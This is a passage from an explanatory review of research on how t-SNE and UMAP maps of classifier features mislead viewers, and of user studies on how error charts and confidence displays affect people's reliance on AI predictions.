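The researchers then checked whether the perturbation score distinguished the textures from the familiar photographs within those three clusters. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen texture photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar photograph. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

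| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perturbation score | 0.75 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.698 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.410 |

An AUROC of 0.75 is useful but far from reliable, since the familiar photograph would score higher in about a quarter of such pairs. The comparison may also favor the new score. The other two methods learn what normal data look like and flag whatever differs, but the researchers trained them on the same mixture of familiar and texture photographs that the methods had to sort. The researchers considered this fair because the perturbation score has no separate training stage. But someone running a classifier often has its training images and could train the other methods on those alone.

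The perturbation scores also rose with the classifier's predictive entropy, with correlations of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.64 in the three clusters. The classifier tended to be less sure about the images with the least secure positions. Some of this link may come from the textures, which could score high on both measures. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 41% of the variation (0.64 squared), so the perturbation score can't substitute for entropy.

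The result also doesn't mean that viewers can see entropy in the positions. The researchers had to calculate an extra score to find the insecure points, because many looked like ordinary cluster members. They also didn't test how well entropy separates the textures, although a designer can calculate it from the classifier's probabilities with very little computation.

### One map from very different datasets

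The gaps between clusters are no better a guide than the positions of single points. Bergam and colleagues prove this using the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the map t-SNE produces.

The earlier example of a photograph with three neighbours shows why. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives the following:

| Neighbour | Squared distance, before and after | Distance, before and after | Probability at width 1, before and after |
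|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 101 | 1.00, 10.05 | 0.62, 0.62 |
| B | 2, 102 | 1.41, 10.10 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| C | 9, 109 | 3.00, 10.44 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Neighbour C was three times as far away as A, and is now only 4% farther away. But the probabilities are the same, because

exp(−(d² + 100) / 2) = exp(−50) × exp(−d² / 2)

The factor exp(−50) appears in every numerator and in the total, so it cancels out. The perplexity at each width is also unchanged, so the software chooses the same widths. t-SNE then uses only the probabilities, so the added distance does not affect the map.

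Such data can exist if the feature vectors have enough dimensions. Suppose each photograph gets its own extra feature, which is √50 for that photograph and zero for all the others. Any two photographs then differ by √50 in two of the new features, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Random noise in many dimensions also pushes every pair of inputs apart by nearly the same amount.

Bergam and colleagues measured cluster strength with the silhouette score. An input's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). Here a is the input's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means strong separation, and a score near 0 means hardly any. For example, if every distance within the cluster is 1 and every distance to the nearest other cluster is 3, the score is 0.67. Adding 100 to all the squared distances lowers the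 score to 0.04 without changing the map.

They proved that for any dataset with a positive average silhouette score, there is an "impostor" dataset with a score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps. They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and the two datasets' t-SNE maps were almost impossible to tell apart. When they tried UMAP on the same pair, the clusters changed places, but the impostor's map still looked just as clustered.

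Almost identical datasets can also give very different maps. The researchers took 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, and got strikingly different maps depending on the changes. They proved that any map t-SNE can produce can also come from a dataset whose points are almost equally far apart. This matters in practice because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

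These results are less damaging than they may sound. The researchers constructed the impostors deliberately, and each impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours from nearest to farthest. Ignoring a constant added to all distances may even be useful, since it can filter out noise that would otherwise hide real groups. Running PCA before t-SNE also breaks the exact equivalence, although Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for datasets with very different cluster strengths.

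The theorem is also about distances between feature vectors, not confidence. If the classifier's last layer ignored the extra features in the example above, the confidence of every prediction would stay the same even though the clusters had become much weaker. So a wide gap on the map doesn't show that the classes are far apart in the features, and neither the gap on the map nor the distance in the features shows how confident the classifier is.

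### Outliers and hubs

Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE limits how far a point can be from the rest of the map, which can make it harder for viewers to spot strange inputs that a classifier isn't equipped to handle. Bergam and colleagues define a point's outlier number as the width of the empty strip separating it from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1 if their diameter is smaller than that). This number can be arbitrarily large in the data, but it can't be much more than 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map with many points.

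The limit exists because even the most unusual input has neighbour probabilities that add up to one, so other points pull it back if it moves too far away. On a 10-unit-wide map of dogs, a teapot could be at most about 33 units away. In the researchers' experiments, t-SNE rarely gave an outlier number above 0.2, which would be a gap of 2 units on this map, and it placed some outliers among the other points.

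They saw the effect in a sample of 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent. In the original 30 dimensions, all the fraudulent records counted as outliers. t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP also hid distant outliers and tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often left them at the edge.

A point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE map more than a distant one. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the average of the dataset and ran t-SNE again, the clusters disappeared from the map but remained clear on a PCA plot.

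In high dimensions, the average of a set of points can be closer to every point than the points are to one another. If 400 points are all 1 unit apart, their average is about 0.71 units from each. Bergam and colleagues describe an average point like this as a hub that glues the clusters together. Because it is every other point's nearest neighbour, it takes a large share of the neighbour probability that would otherwise hold each cluster together, especially at low perplexity.

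Liu and colleagues found that one more input hardly changes a map, but they added ordinary inputs and restarted from a finished layout, while Bergam and colleagues chose the most disruptive position they could. Bergam and colleagues' example shows that the features can be clustered even when the map isn't, but not how often a hub would turn up by chance in a real classifier's data. When they added 220 disruptive points to a set of 2,225 real news articles, the map's silhouette score fell by about half. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the clusters intact.

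### What nearby points can still tell a viewer

Bergam and colleagues' theorems don't rule out a more modest use of the map, because the impostor datasets preserve the order of neighbours. A reader can look at the points closest to a new image to see which images the network represents in a similar way. t-SNE suits this use because its objective mostly rewards keeping similar inputs together, but two points can be close on the map without being close in the features.

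Some errors of this kind are unavoidable. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat the data as a graph in which lines connect neighbouring inputs. A faithful plot would put connected points closer than some distance r and unconnected points at least r apart. A flat plot can't do this for a photograph with six neighbours that aren't neighbours of each other, because only five such points fit around it. Snoeck and colleagues proved that for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if the plot may let neighbours and non-neighbours overlap to some extent.

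"Almost all graphs" includes many that look nothing like a classifier's features. Training pushes features towards tight groups in which every input neighbours every other, and such groups are easy to draw. However, the researchers found that graphs with clear clusters also typically need more than two or three dimensions, so even a good map of a good classifier will probably get some neighbours wrong.

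Li and Mossel studied the extreme case of many random points on a high-dimensional sphere, where nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. The layout with the best possible t-SNE score squeezes almost all of them into a tiny area. Even after zooming in, most points are next to some point that was not close to them in the data. This result assumes one fixed width for every input and concerns the best possible layout, which the software may never reach. When they ran t-SNE on a sphere split into two caps, their examples mostly suggested that it could separate the caps while scrambling the neighbours within each.

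If a map shows the wrong neighbours, the errors can carry over into later analysis. In genomics, researchers sometimes use neighbours on a two-dimensional map to draw arrows showing how cells develop. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found that these arrows could point the wrong way or suggest paths of development that weren't there. It is safer to find an image's neighbours in the original feature vectors and use the map only to display them. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) also demonstrates software that can flag neighbourhoods a map has split up.

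The interior of a cluster can contain cats that the network confidently mistook for dogs, as well as unfamiliar textures, so a point's position there doesn't make its prediction reliable. Distance from the clusters is no better as a warning, because t-SNE limits how far away a strange input can land. A point in a gap between clusters may well be ambiguous and is worth checking, but the absence of such points doesn't show that the predictions are reliable.

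On t-SNE maps, ambiguous inputs tend to land at the edge of a cluster, as do many outliers. Plenty of ordinary inputs land there too, so a position at the edge is a reason to check the image and the classifier's probabilities, not a measure of uncertainty.

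## How do people read embedding maps, and what do they get wrong?

People can misread an embedding map by making errors of perception or errors of inference. Errors of perception are mistakes about the picture itself, such as seeing two groups of dots as more separate than they are. People make errors of inference when they misunderstand what the picture means. For example, someone may correctly see a wide gap between the Chihuahuas and the miniature pinschers, then wrongly conclude that the classifier has no trouble telling them apart. Looking at the map more closely won't correct that conclusion, because the map does show a wide gap.

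### Using maps for tasks they don't suit

Much of the evidence on what people infer from maps comes from how researchers use them in published work. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers from visualization journals and conferences that plotted data with dimensionality reduction. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. The other common methods were PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is designed to preserve the distances between all pairs of points. Two reviewers recorded what researchers wanted to learn from each plot and identified seven tasks. They then used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit each task.

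Here are the seven tasks, applied to a map of dog photographs.

| Task | Example | Better suited |
|---|---|---|
| Find neighbours | Which photographs are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find outliers | Which photographs belong to no group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find clusters | How many groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Compare distances between points | How different are these two photographs? | PCA, MDS |
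| Judge class separation | How distinct are Chihuahuas from miniature pinschers? | PCA, MDS |
| Compare distances between clusters | Are Chihuahuas closer to pinschers or to Havanese? | PCA, MDS |
| Compare cluster densities | Which breed's photographs vary most? | PCA, MDS |

Jeon and colleagues defined misuse as applying a method to a task it doesn't suit. Most papers used suitable methods for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but far fewer did so for the other four tasks. t-SNE accounted for the most cases of misuse, and UMAP had the highest rate. Researchers also misused PCA and MDS about half the time, so the problem goes beyond the two most popular methods. In 44% of the papers, researchers gave no reason for choosing their method. Others defended t-SNE or UMAP as faithful to the data, even when their task depended on distances that these methods don't preserve.

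Researchers who misuse a map may still reach the right conclusion or confirm it in some other way. The reviewers also judged each method without considering its settings, because almost none of the papers reported them.

Some entries in the table are also debatable. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as better for finding outliers partly because of a user study, *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021), in which both methods beat PCA at this task. But PCA did better than t-SNE on the fraudulent records in Bergam and colleagues' study, so the better method probably depends on the kind of outlier.

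Judging class separation is the task most relevant to classifiers, because people often use these maps to explain how a trained model distinguishes its classes. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP can show how much classes mix, even though they exaggerate gaps. Overlap between Chihuahuas and miniature pinschers on a map is therefore better evidence of how separable the two classes are than a clean gap would be.

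### How four other fields use the plots

t-SNE is less dominant outside visualization research. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed biology, chemistry, physics and business in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, and found that researchers used PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. PCA plots can mislead in the opposite direction. De Bodt and colleagues note that points which overlap on a PCA plot may be far apart in directions that the plot leaves out. So the same classifier's features can look too mixed on a PCA plot and too neatly separated on a t-SNE map.

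Cashman and colleagues found that researchers often used the plots to look for patterns to investigate (exploratory analysis) and to test claims (confirmatory analysis). They warn that some of these uses may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. A common mistake among inexperienced users is to assume that the distance between two clusters reflects how similar they are.

De Bodt and colleagues defend using maps for exploration. Their own maps have revealed clusters of retracted papers in collections of abstracts, and maps can also expose duplicated samples and incorrect labels. They recommend testing any such pattern independently and never using a two-dimensional map to support a definitive scientific statement. On a classifier's map, an odd cluster of Havanese might lead someone to open the photographs and discover that a whole batch is mislabeled. The photographs would then be the evidence,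 so it wouldn't matter much if the map had distorted the distances.

### What people conclude from different maps

Experiments can show what readers would have concluded from a better map, which a review of papers can't. According to Jeon and colleagues' summary of the 2021 user study, participants identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared the distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. So participants' accuracy depended on whether the method suited the question.

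In another experiment, *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* tested whether people could match a map to its data. The researchers simulated datasets with three clusters of different shapes and sizes and varied the distances between them. Participants saw a two-dimensional map and a tour (a sequence of many linear projections of a dataset) and said whether both showed the same data. t-SNE and UMAP displayed the distances between clusters very differently, which led people to interpret the data differently.

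The tour gave participants something to compare the map with, which people who see only a t-SNE map don't have. But recognising a dataset is a very different task from judging a classifier, and neither experiment had participants judge how certain a model was about a particular case.

### Why researchers choose t-SNE and UMAP

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who regularly use dimensionality reduction. Six were visual analytics researchers, and the other six worked in fields such as chemistry, bioinformatics and computer vision. Many knew little about the methods. Five had trouble choosing a final map because the results changed so much with the settings, and three of those five weren't sure which settings to use. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart.

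Social pressure also influenced which methods people chose. Five interviewees said that colleagues had recommended t-SNE or UMAP, and one had used UMAP on an advisor's recommendation without checking whether it was suitable. Three chose UMAP because they thought peer reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. A popular method can therefore stay popular because researchers copy it from published papers, and their own papers then make it look more standard.

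Eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a map that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done this without understanding what the settings did. This is risky for a map of a classifier because a designer might try ten perplexities and keep the map with the cleanest gaps. Viewers would then see the version in which the classes look easiest to tell apart and wouldn't know about the other nine.

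The team then asked eight specialists in dimensionality reduction why years of published warnings hadn't solved the problem. Five blamed software, because t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained libraries, while working versions of other methods are hard to find. Three of them wanted new libraries that offer a wider choice of methods. Two said even survey papers written to help are too difficult for beginners, and two suspected that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters.

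All eight interviewees agreed that misuse persists, but this is weak evidence of how common it is, because Jeon and colleagues recruited them from people who had written papers about the misuse. One said that false positives were "undoubtedly occurring somewhere at this very moment", which is plausible, but the interviews provide no estimate of how many there are.

Jeon and colleagues point out that libraries for many alternative methods already exist, so people also need help finding and using them. They propose software that handles tedious configuration and warns users about unsuitable settings, but leaves the final choice of method to the analyst. They worry that full automation would remove any reason to learn how the methods work. In the meantime, they suggest that analysts first decide on the task, then choose a method and quality measure that suit it, tune the settings against that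 measure rather than by how good the map looks, and check where the map is distorted.

### The appeal of a striking map

The two specialists' suspicion has some experimental support. *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "visual interestingness" for a bias towards attractive or eye-catching maps over ones that represent the data faithfully. In the paper's user study, this bias affected which maps practitioners preferred for analysis. It was stronger when colours marked the labels and when people had less time to look.

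This bias affects which map a person chooses, not how they perceive it or what they infer from it, so someone who prefers a striking map can still read it correctly. But their choice determines what everyone else sees, and an exaggerated gap makes errors of inference more likely.

This bias is especially likely with maps of classifiers because designers usually colour them by class. People tend to see objects as a group when they are close together or the same colour. On a map of a late layer, points of the same class mostly sit together, so the classes form solid blocks of colour that are easy to see at a glance. The result about colour concerns labels, though, so it doesn't show whether colouring the points by confidence or entropy would have the same effect. Viewing time may also matter, since a researcher can study a map for an hour, while someone using a classifier to label hundreds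 of photographs may look at each display for a few seconds.

In *DumbleDR* (2021), people picked "good" and "misleading" maps from sets of scatter plots of image data, and the researchers used those choices to train a model that predicts preferences from computed quality measures. According to Jeon and colleagues, both this study and Doh and colleagues' study found that clear separation between clusters is a key factor in which maps people prefer.

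*DumbleDR* proposes using its model to rank maps of new datasets. That would help find maps that people like. But if people like clean gaps whether or not the data contain them, a model trained on their choices will probably learn the same preference.

Some standard quality measures have a similar bias, even though they weren't trained on human choices. Jeon's dissertation (2025) shows that measures based on class labels often treat each class as a real cluster in the data, so they reward a map for separating the classes even if the classes overlap in the original features.

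Suppose the breeds' separation scores 0.2 in the classifier's features, 0.7 on one map and 0.25 on another. If we judged the maps only by their own separation scores, the first would rank higher. Jeon proposes measuring separation both in the original data and on the map, and ranking maps higher when the two scores are closer, which would put the second map ahead. Ordinary separation scores aren't comparable between, say, 512 dimensions and two, so the method adjusts them first.

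If a classifier confuses two breeds because their features overlap, a good map should show that overlap. The usual label-based score penalises it, so a designer who relies on the score will tend to choose a map that hides the classifier's weakness.

### Judging how separate two classes look

Even when a map is faithful, people have to judge by eye how separate its classes are. Bae, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering How Scatterplot Features Skew Visual Class Separation*, studied this with 150 people and 294 scatter plots made from real datasets. Each plot had one class in blue and one in orange, and participants chose which of two plots had the more separated colours. The vote was unanimous on some pairs and eight to seven on another.

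Researchers have developed formulas to predict such judgements. One counts the points that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of the other. This works for two round clouds, but it can fail if one class forms a crescent around the other. A viewer may see a clean boundary even though many crescent points lie closer to the other class's centre, which lowers the score. Bae and colleagues note that most existing formulas had been tested on a limited range of plots, often with roughly bell-shaped classes.

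The researchers measured 70 features of the plots, including how dense each class was, what shape it formed and how complex the boundary was. No single feature explained people's choices well. A model combining 26 of them predicted the choices better than the best existing formula. However, the researchers selected those features using data from the same study, so new plots would provide a stronger test.

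When participants disagreed with the formula, they were not necessarily wrong, because they were judging how the plots looked, which has no independent correct answer. Maps with the same separation score can look quite different to viewers, who can also disagree with each other about a single map.

When a map has too many points, large classes can cover small ones. To reduce this, de Bodt and colleagues recommend drawing smaller, more transparent points in random order. On a classifier's map, the hidden points could easily be the few misclassified photographs that a viewer most needs to see.

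### How the previous plot changes the next judgement

People's judgements also depend on what they have just seen. *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, by Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair, reports five studies with a total of 726 people after exclusions. Participants rated how separable two groups of coloured dots were. The researchers suspected that seeing clear cases would influence judgements of ambiguous ones, but their first study gave mixed results, possibly because its plots differed in too many ways. So they switched to pairs of nearly identical round clouds of dots and varied only the distance between the centres.

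In the fourth study, 243 people rated four plots on a slider, without practice. One group started with two clearly separate clouds and the other with two clouds that lay on top of each other. Both groups then rated the same ambiguous plot, in which the centres were two standard deviations apart. The group that started with the clear separation rated the ambiguous plot as less separable than the other group did, and gave the other plots lower ratings too.

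The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which the first plot sets the standard for later ones. The effect may come partly from how people used the slider. Both groups could have seen the ambiguous plot the same way but rated it differently because their first plots had given them different ideas of what the ends of the scale meant.

The fifth study found an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers had 64 people rate long series of random plots on a scale from 1 to 5, and analysed about 28,000 of the ratings. This formula fitted them best:

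rating = 0.613 + 0.996 × current distance + 0.073 × previous distance

When the clouds in the current plot are 2 standard deviations apart, the predicted rating is 2.61 if the previous plot's clouds were 0 standard deviations apart and 2.90 if they were 4 apart. So a well-separated plot made the next one look slightly more separable. The researchers call this priming, and its effect was about 7% as strong as that of the current plot.

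A shift of 0.29 points on a five-point scale is small, and it would usually be smaller, because 4 was the largest distance in the study. It would matter mainly for borderline cases. Someone comparing a striking t-SNE map with a blurry PCA plot of the same classifier might judge the PCA plot differently if it came first. The two studies found opposite effects, so they don't show which way that judgement would move.

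### Does expertise help?

Even researchers misuse these maps. The misuses in Jeon and colleagues' review got past peer reviewers at major visualization venues, who should know the methods unusually well. The pattern persisted when the team left out papers published before two influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP, from 2016 and 2019. The guides may have helped some individuals, but they didn't end the misuse.

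A radiologist who reads scans well could still misread a map of a scan classifier, because knowing a subject is different from knowing the methods used to map it. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, a guide to reading these plots, quotes a survey by Sedlmair and colleagues of 22 people who used dimensionality reduction to analyse data, of whom 13 struggled and six failed. *Clustrophile* (2017) cites another study in which experts with little experience of dimensionality reduction did not clearly understand its results.

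Experience with the methods seems to change what people look for. De Bodt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Lewis and colleagues in which novices preferred maps with gradual, continuous structure, while experts preferred gradual or clustered maps depending on the dataset. The novices' preference partly conflicts with the evidence that people are drawn to clear clusters, so what draws people may depend on the data, the task or the viewer. Calero Valdez and colleagues conclude from the same study that novices can judge class separation fairly well. These results suggest that expertise helps people judge whether the data are likely to contain clusters more than it helps them see the clusters.

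Knowing a method's limits could prevent many errors of inference. For example, someone who knows that t-SNE exaggerates gaps can discount them. This knowledge may help less with errors of perception. All 64 people in the priming study had experience with visualization or human-computer interaction, but the previous plot still influenced their ratings. Earlier psychological research found that anchoring persists when people know about it.

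## Do numbers and bar charts of confidence help people know when to rely on a classifier?

People misread embedding maps, but that is a reason to avoid them only if simpler displays work better. The main alternatives are charts of a classifier's past errors, and numbers or bars that show its confidence in a single prediction. Many people misunderstand the error charts. Confidence scores lead people to rely more on predictions with high scores, but often don't make people's decisions more accurate.

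### Reading charts of past errors

Suppose a classifier has to find the Chihuahuas among ten photographs of Chihuahuas and miniature pinschers. A table of its results, known as a confusion matrix, might look like this:

| | Labelled "Chihuahua" | Labelled "miniature pinscher" |
|---|---|---|
| **Really a Chihuahua** | 3 true positives | 1 false negative |
| **Really a miniature pinscher** | 2 false positives | 4 true negatives |

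"Positive" means the classifier labelled the dog a Chihuahua, and "false" means the label is wrong. A false positive is therefore a pinscher labelled "Chihuahua", and a false negative is a Chihuahua the classifier missed. People who think "positive" means the dog really is a Chihuahua will swap the two terms.

Readers can also easily confuse the actual class with the predicted class. The classifier correctly labelled three of the four Chihuahuas (75%), but only three of the five photographs it labelled "Chihuahua" show one (60%). Someone deciding whether to accept a "Chihuahua" label needs the 60% figure. If they read along the row instead of down the column, they will get 75% and trust the label too much.

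Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2018), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, studied these confusions with 18 people. Six worked in machine learning, six had a background in mathematics but not machine learning, and six had neither. Two people from each group used each of three displays:

- tables like the one above
- ROC curves, which plot the share of positives that a classifier finds against the share of negatives it wrongly flags
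- a simplified bar chart called Classee.

Participants answered 15 questions about invented data and rated their confidence in each answer. On the six questions about two classes, both expert groups made almost no mistakes with any display. Non-experts made more, and those using tables were overconfident. On the nine questions about several classes, participants began to make many mistakes when they had to predict errors in new data, such as whether the classifier would overestimate the size of a class. People using the bar chart soon made few mistakes, but people using the other displays continued to make many.

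In a longer account of the study, Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues report that 12 of the 18 participants struggled with terms such as "false positive", including some who worked in machine learning. Ten had trouble with which class a misclassified object came from and which class the classifier put it in. Five of the six people using tables confused false positives with false negatives.

The bar chart has one bar for each actual breed and places each dog above or below a zero line according to the breed the classifier predicted. For the ten photographs, the Chihuahua bar would have three units above the line and one below, and the pinscher bar would have two above and four below.

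The study had only two people for each combination of background and display, so it is more useful for finding mistakes than for ranking the displays. The researchers were also testing their own design.

Even someone who reads an error chart perfectly learns only how often the classifier is wrong. In the example, two of the five "Chihuahua" labels are wrong, but the chart doesn't show which two. To decide whether to rely on a particular label, people need information about that prediction.

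### Confidence scores and reliance

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether confidence scores help people know when to rely on a classifier. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts from 1994 census data, such as age and occupation. After making a prediction, each person could keep it or switch to the AI's prediction. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it would be right about similar people. These scores were well calibrated.

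The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI had scored 84% in ordinary testing, but the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, which gave participants an unusually large share of low-confidence cases.

Without the confidence scores, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often however confident the AI was. With the scores, they switched more often when confidence was above 80%. Below that, the scores made little difference, although people seemed slightly more cautious when confidence was under 60%. The pattern was similar among participants who decided whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, but they measured switching, which is a form of reliance.

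Matching reliance more closely to the AI's confidence did not detectably improve the accuracy of final decisions. When the AI's confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so switching to its answer more often changed few decisions. When its confidence was low, people had a reason to keep their own answers, but those answers were no better than the AI's. The AI was more accurate than the participants in every confidence band, although its lead was smaller when its confidence was low.

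The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second AI without marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, and telling these participants that the AI lacked information they had. This had no detectable effect on how often people switched. The advantage was probably too small to matter, because leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy in ordinary testing by only one percentage point.

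Zhang and colleagues also gave nine other people a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. These people switched at about the same rate whether the AI was confident or not. The researchers had hoped that weak or conflicting bars would warn people, but found no sign that they did.

### Frequencies, question marks and violin plots

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared three ways of presenting a model's confidence, which were raw, calibrated, and calibrated and expressed as a frequency. People who saw the frequencies adjusted their reliance to the model's uncertainty more appropriately. But when the AI was wrong and people had initially chosen a different answer, no presentation detectably reduced how often they switched to the AI's answer. These results are compatible because someone who follows confidence closely will also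 follow the AI when it is confident and wrong.

A related experiment used a model that predicts a quantity instead of a class. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, asked people to estimate how applicants to a graduate school ranked in their chances of admission. The model's forecast appeared either alone, with a violin plot whose shape showed the full spread of likely values, or with golden question marks, where more marks meant more uncertainty. The researchers tested 50 people, then repeated the experiment with 27 others and different applicants, and reported only the results that held in both groups.

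The uncertainty displays made people more likely to use the model's forecasts when it was fairly certain, but had no significant effect when it was uncertain. People's behaviour matched the model's uncertainty better with the question marks than with the violin plot, even though the question marks contained less information. A detailed picture of a distribution may be harder to turn into a decision than a simple rating.

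This experiment and the one by Zhang and colleagues both suggest that showing uncertainty does more to encourage people to rely on confident predictions than to discourage them from relying on doubtful ones. That can help if people would otherwise reject good advice, but it does little to prevent over-reliance.

People's reliance on a classifier also depends on their confidence in their own judgement. In *Why not both?* (2023), reliance fell by 7.8% when participants were confident in their own judgement, but rose by only 2.4% when the model's confidence was high. The model's confidence had a larger effect, 9.8%, in the group that saw it for each prediction without explanations or overall error rates. Showing more information alongside a confidence score may therefore weaken the score's influence.

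None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a bar instead of a percentage. Iuzzolino and colleagues studied trust in a classifier after a labelling task, and included bars in their experiment with seven displays.

### When the confidence is wrong

Miscalibrated confidence can lead people to rely on a classifier too much or too little. In the city-photograph experiment, Li and colleagues found that the overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong answers and the underconfident AI led them to reject more right ones. People switched to the underconfident AI's answers 40% of the time, compared with 57% for the calibrated AI. The underconfident AI's help raised their accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the calibrated AI.

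Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI noticed that its confidence scores were too low. With the warning and feedback in the second experiment, 76% of a new group noticed, but accuracy still rose by only about 7 points. This group also trusted the AI's predictions less (4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0), even though the predictions were just as accurate. Learning that the confidence scores were wrong seems to have made people doubt the predictions as well.

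More practice may help. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. They got feedback after each of the 50 trials, and the AI was right half the time.

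| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Reversed confidence, where a high score meant the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. Near the end, 44% of the people who saw reversed confidence still hadn't exceeded 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

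The researchers modelled how people translate the AI's reported confidence, c, into the accuracy they expect, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is a person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in confidence. Someone who takes the scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. The average starting values were about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, so people initially trusted low scores too much, treating a confidence of 50% as 65% and a confidence of 20% as about 41%.

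In the model, feedback changes both values in proportion to the person's surprise. If the AI is 90% confident and turns out to be wrong, b and w both fall, so the person trusts the next confident answer less. Over many trials, the person can learn to correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low.

It was easier to learn when to rely on this AI than it is with most classifiers, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time. Users of a real classifier may also wait a long time to learn whether a label was right, or never learn at all.

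A display can't compensate for confidence that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged recordings of an AI choosing puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. This resembles classification because the AI had to pick one of a fixed set of pieces, but it expressed uncertainty in words instead of a chart. People who saw only the AI's ordinary messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong choices, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

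The researchers had used their knowledge of which choices were wrong to decide where to place those expressions of doubt, but a real system wouldn't have that knowledge. They also tried placing them according to the AI's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than guessing would. Poelitz and colleagues found that warnings placed this way could do more harm than good. People can evidently act on a warning, but it has to appear when the AI is actually wrong.

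### Uncertainty in words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether people are more careful with a language model's answers when they see more detail about where the model is uncertain. Their 192 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The model's answers were right on four and wrong on four, and participants could check them by opening links or searching the web.

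One group saw no uncertainty. The other three saw the same answers with uncertainty at different levels:

- **Output level:** one bar for the whole answer.
- **Relation level:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- **Token level:** red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

These are the main results:

| | No uncertainty | Output | Relation | Token |
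|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Opened a link | 56% | No significant change | 32% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No significant change | 25% | No significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, although some participants called it distracting. The diagram of arguments made people check less, perhaps because they treated it as a substitute for looking things up, but it didn't change how often they agreed with the model. The single bar and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

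None of the displays clearly helped people detect the model's errors. People who saw the shaded words agreed with 57% to 58% of the model's wrong answers, depending on the analysis, compared with 47% to 52% for people who saw no uncertainty. But they also agreed with more of the right answers, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the displays changed how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because half the model's answers were wrong, agreeing more often could improve accuracy only if agreement rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

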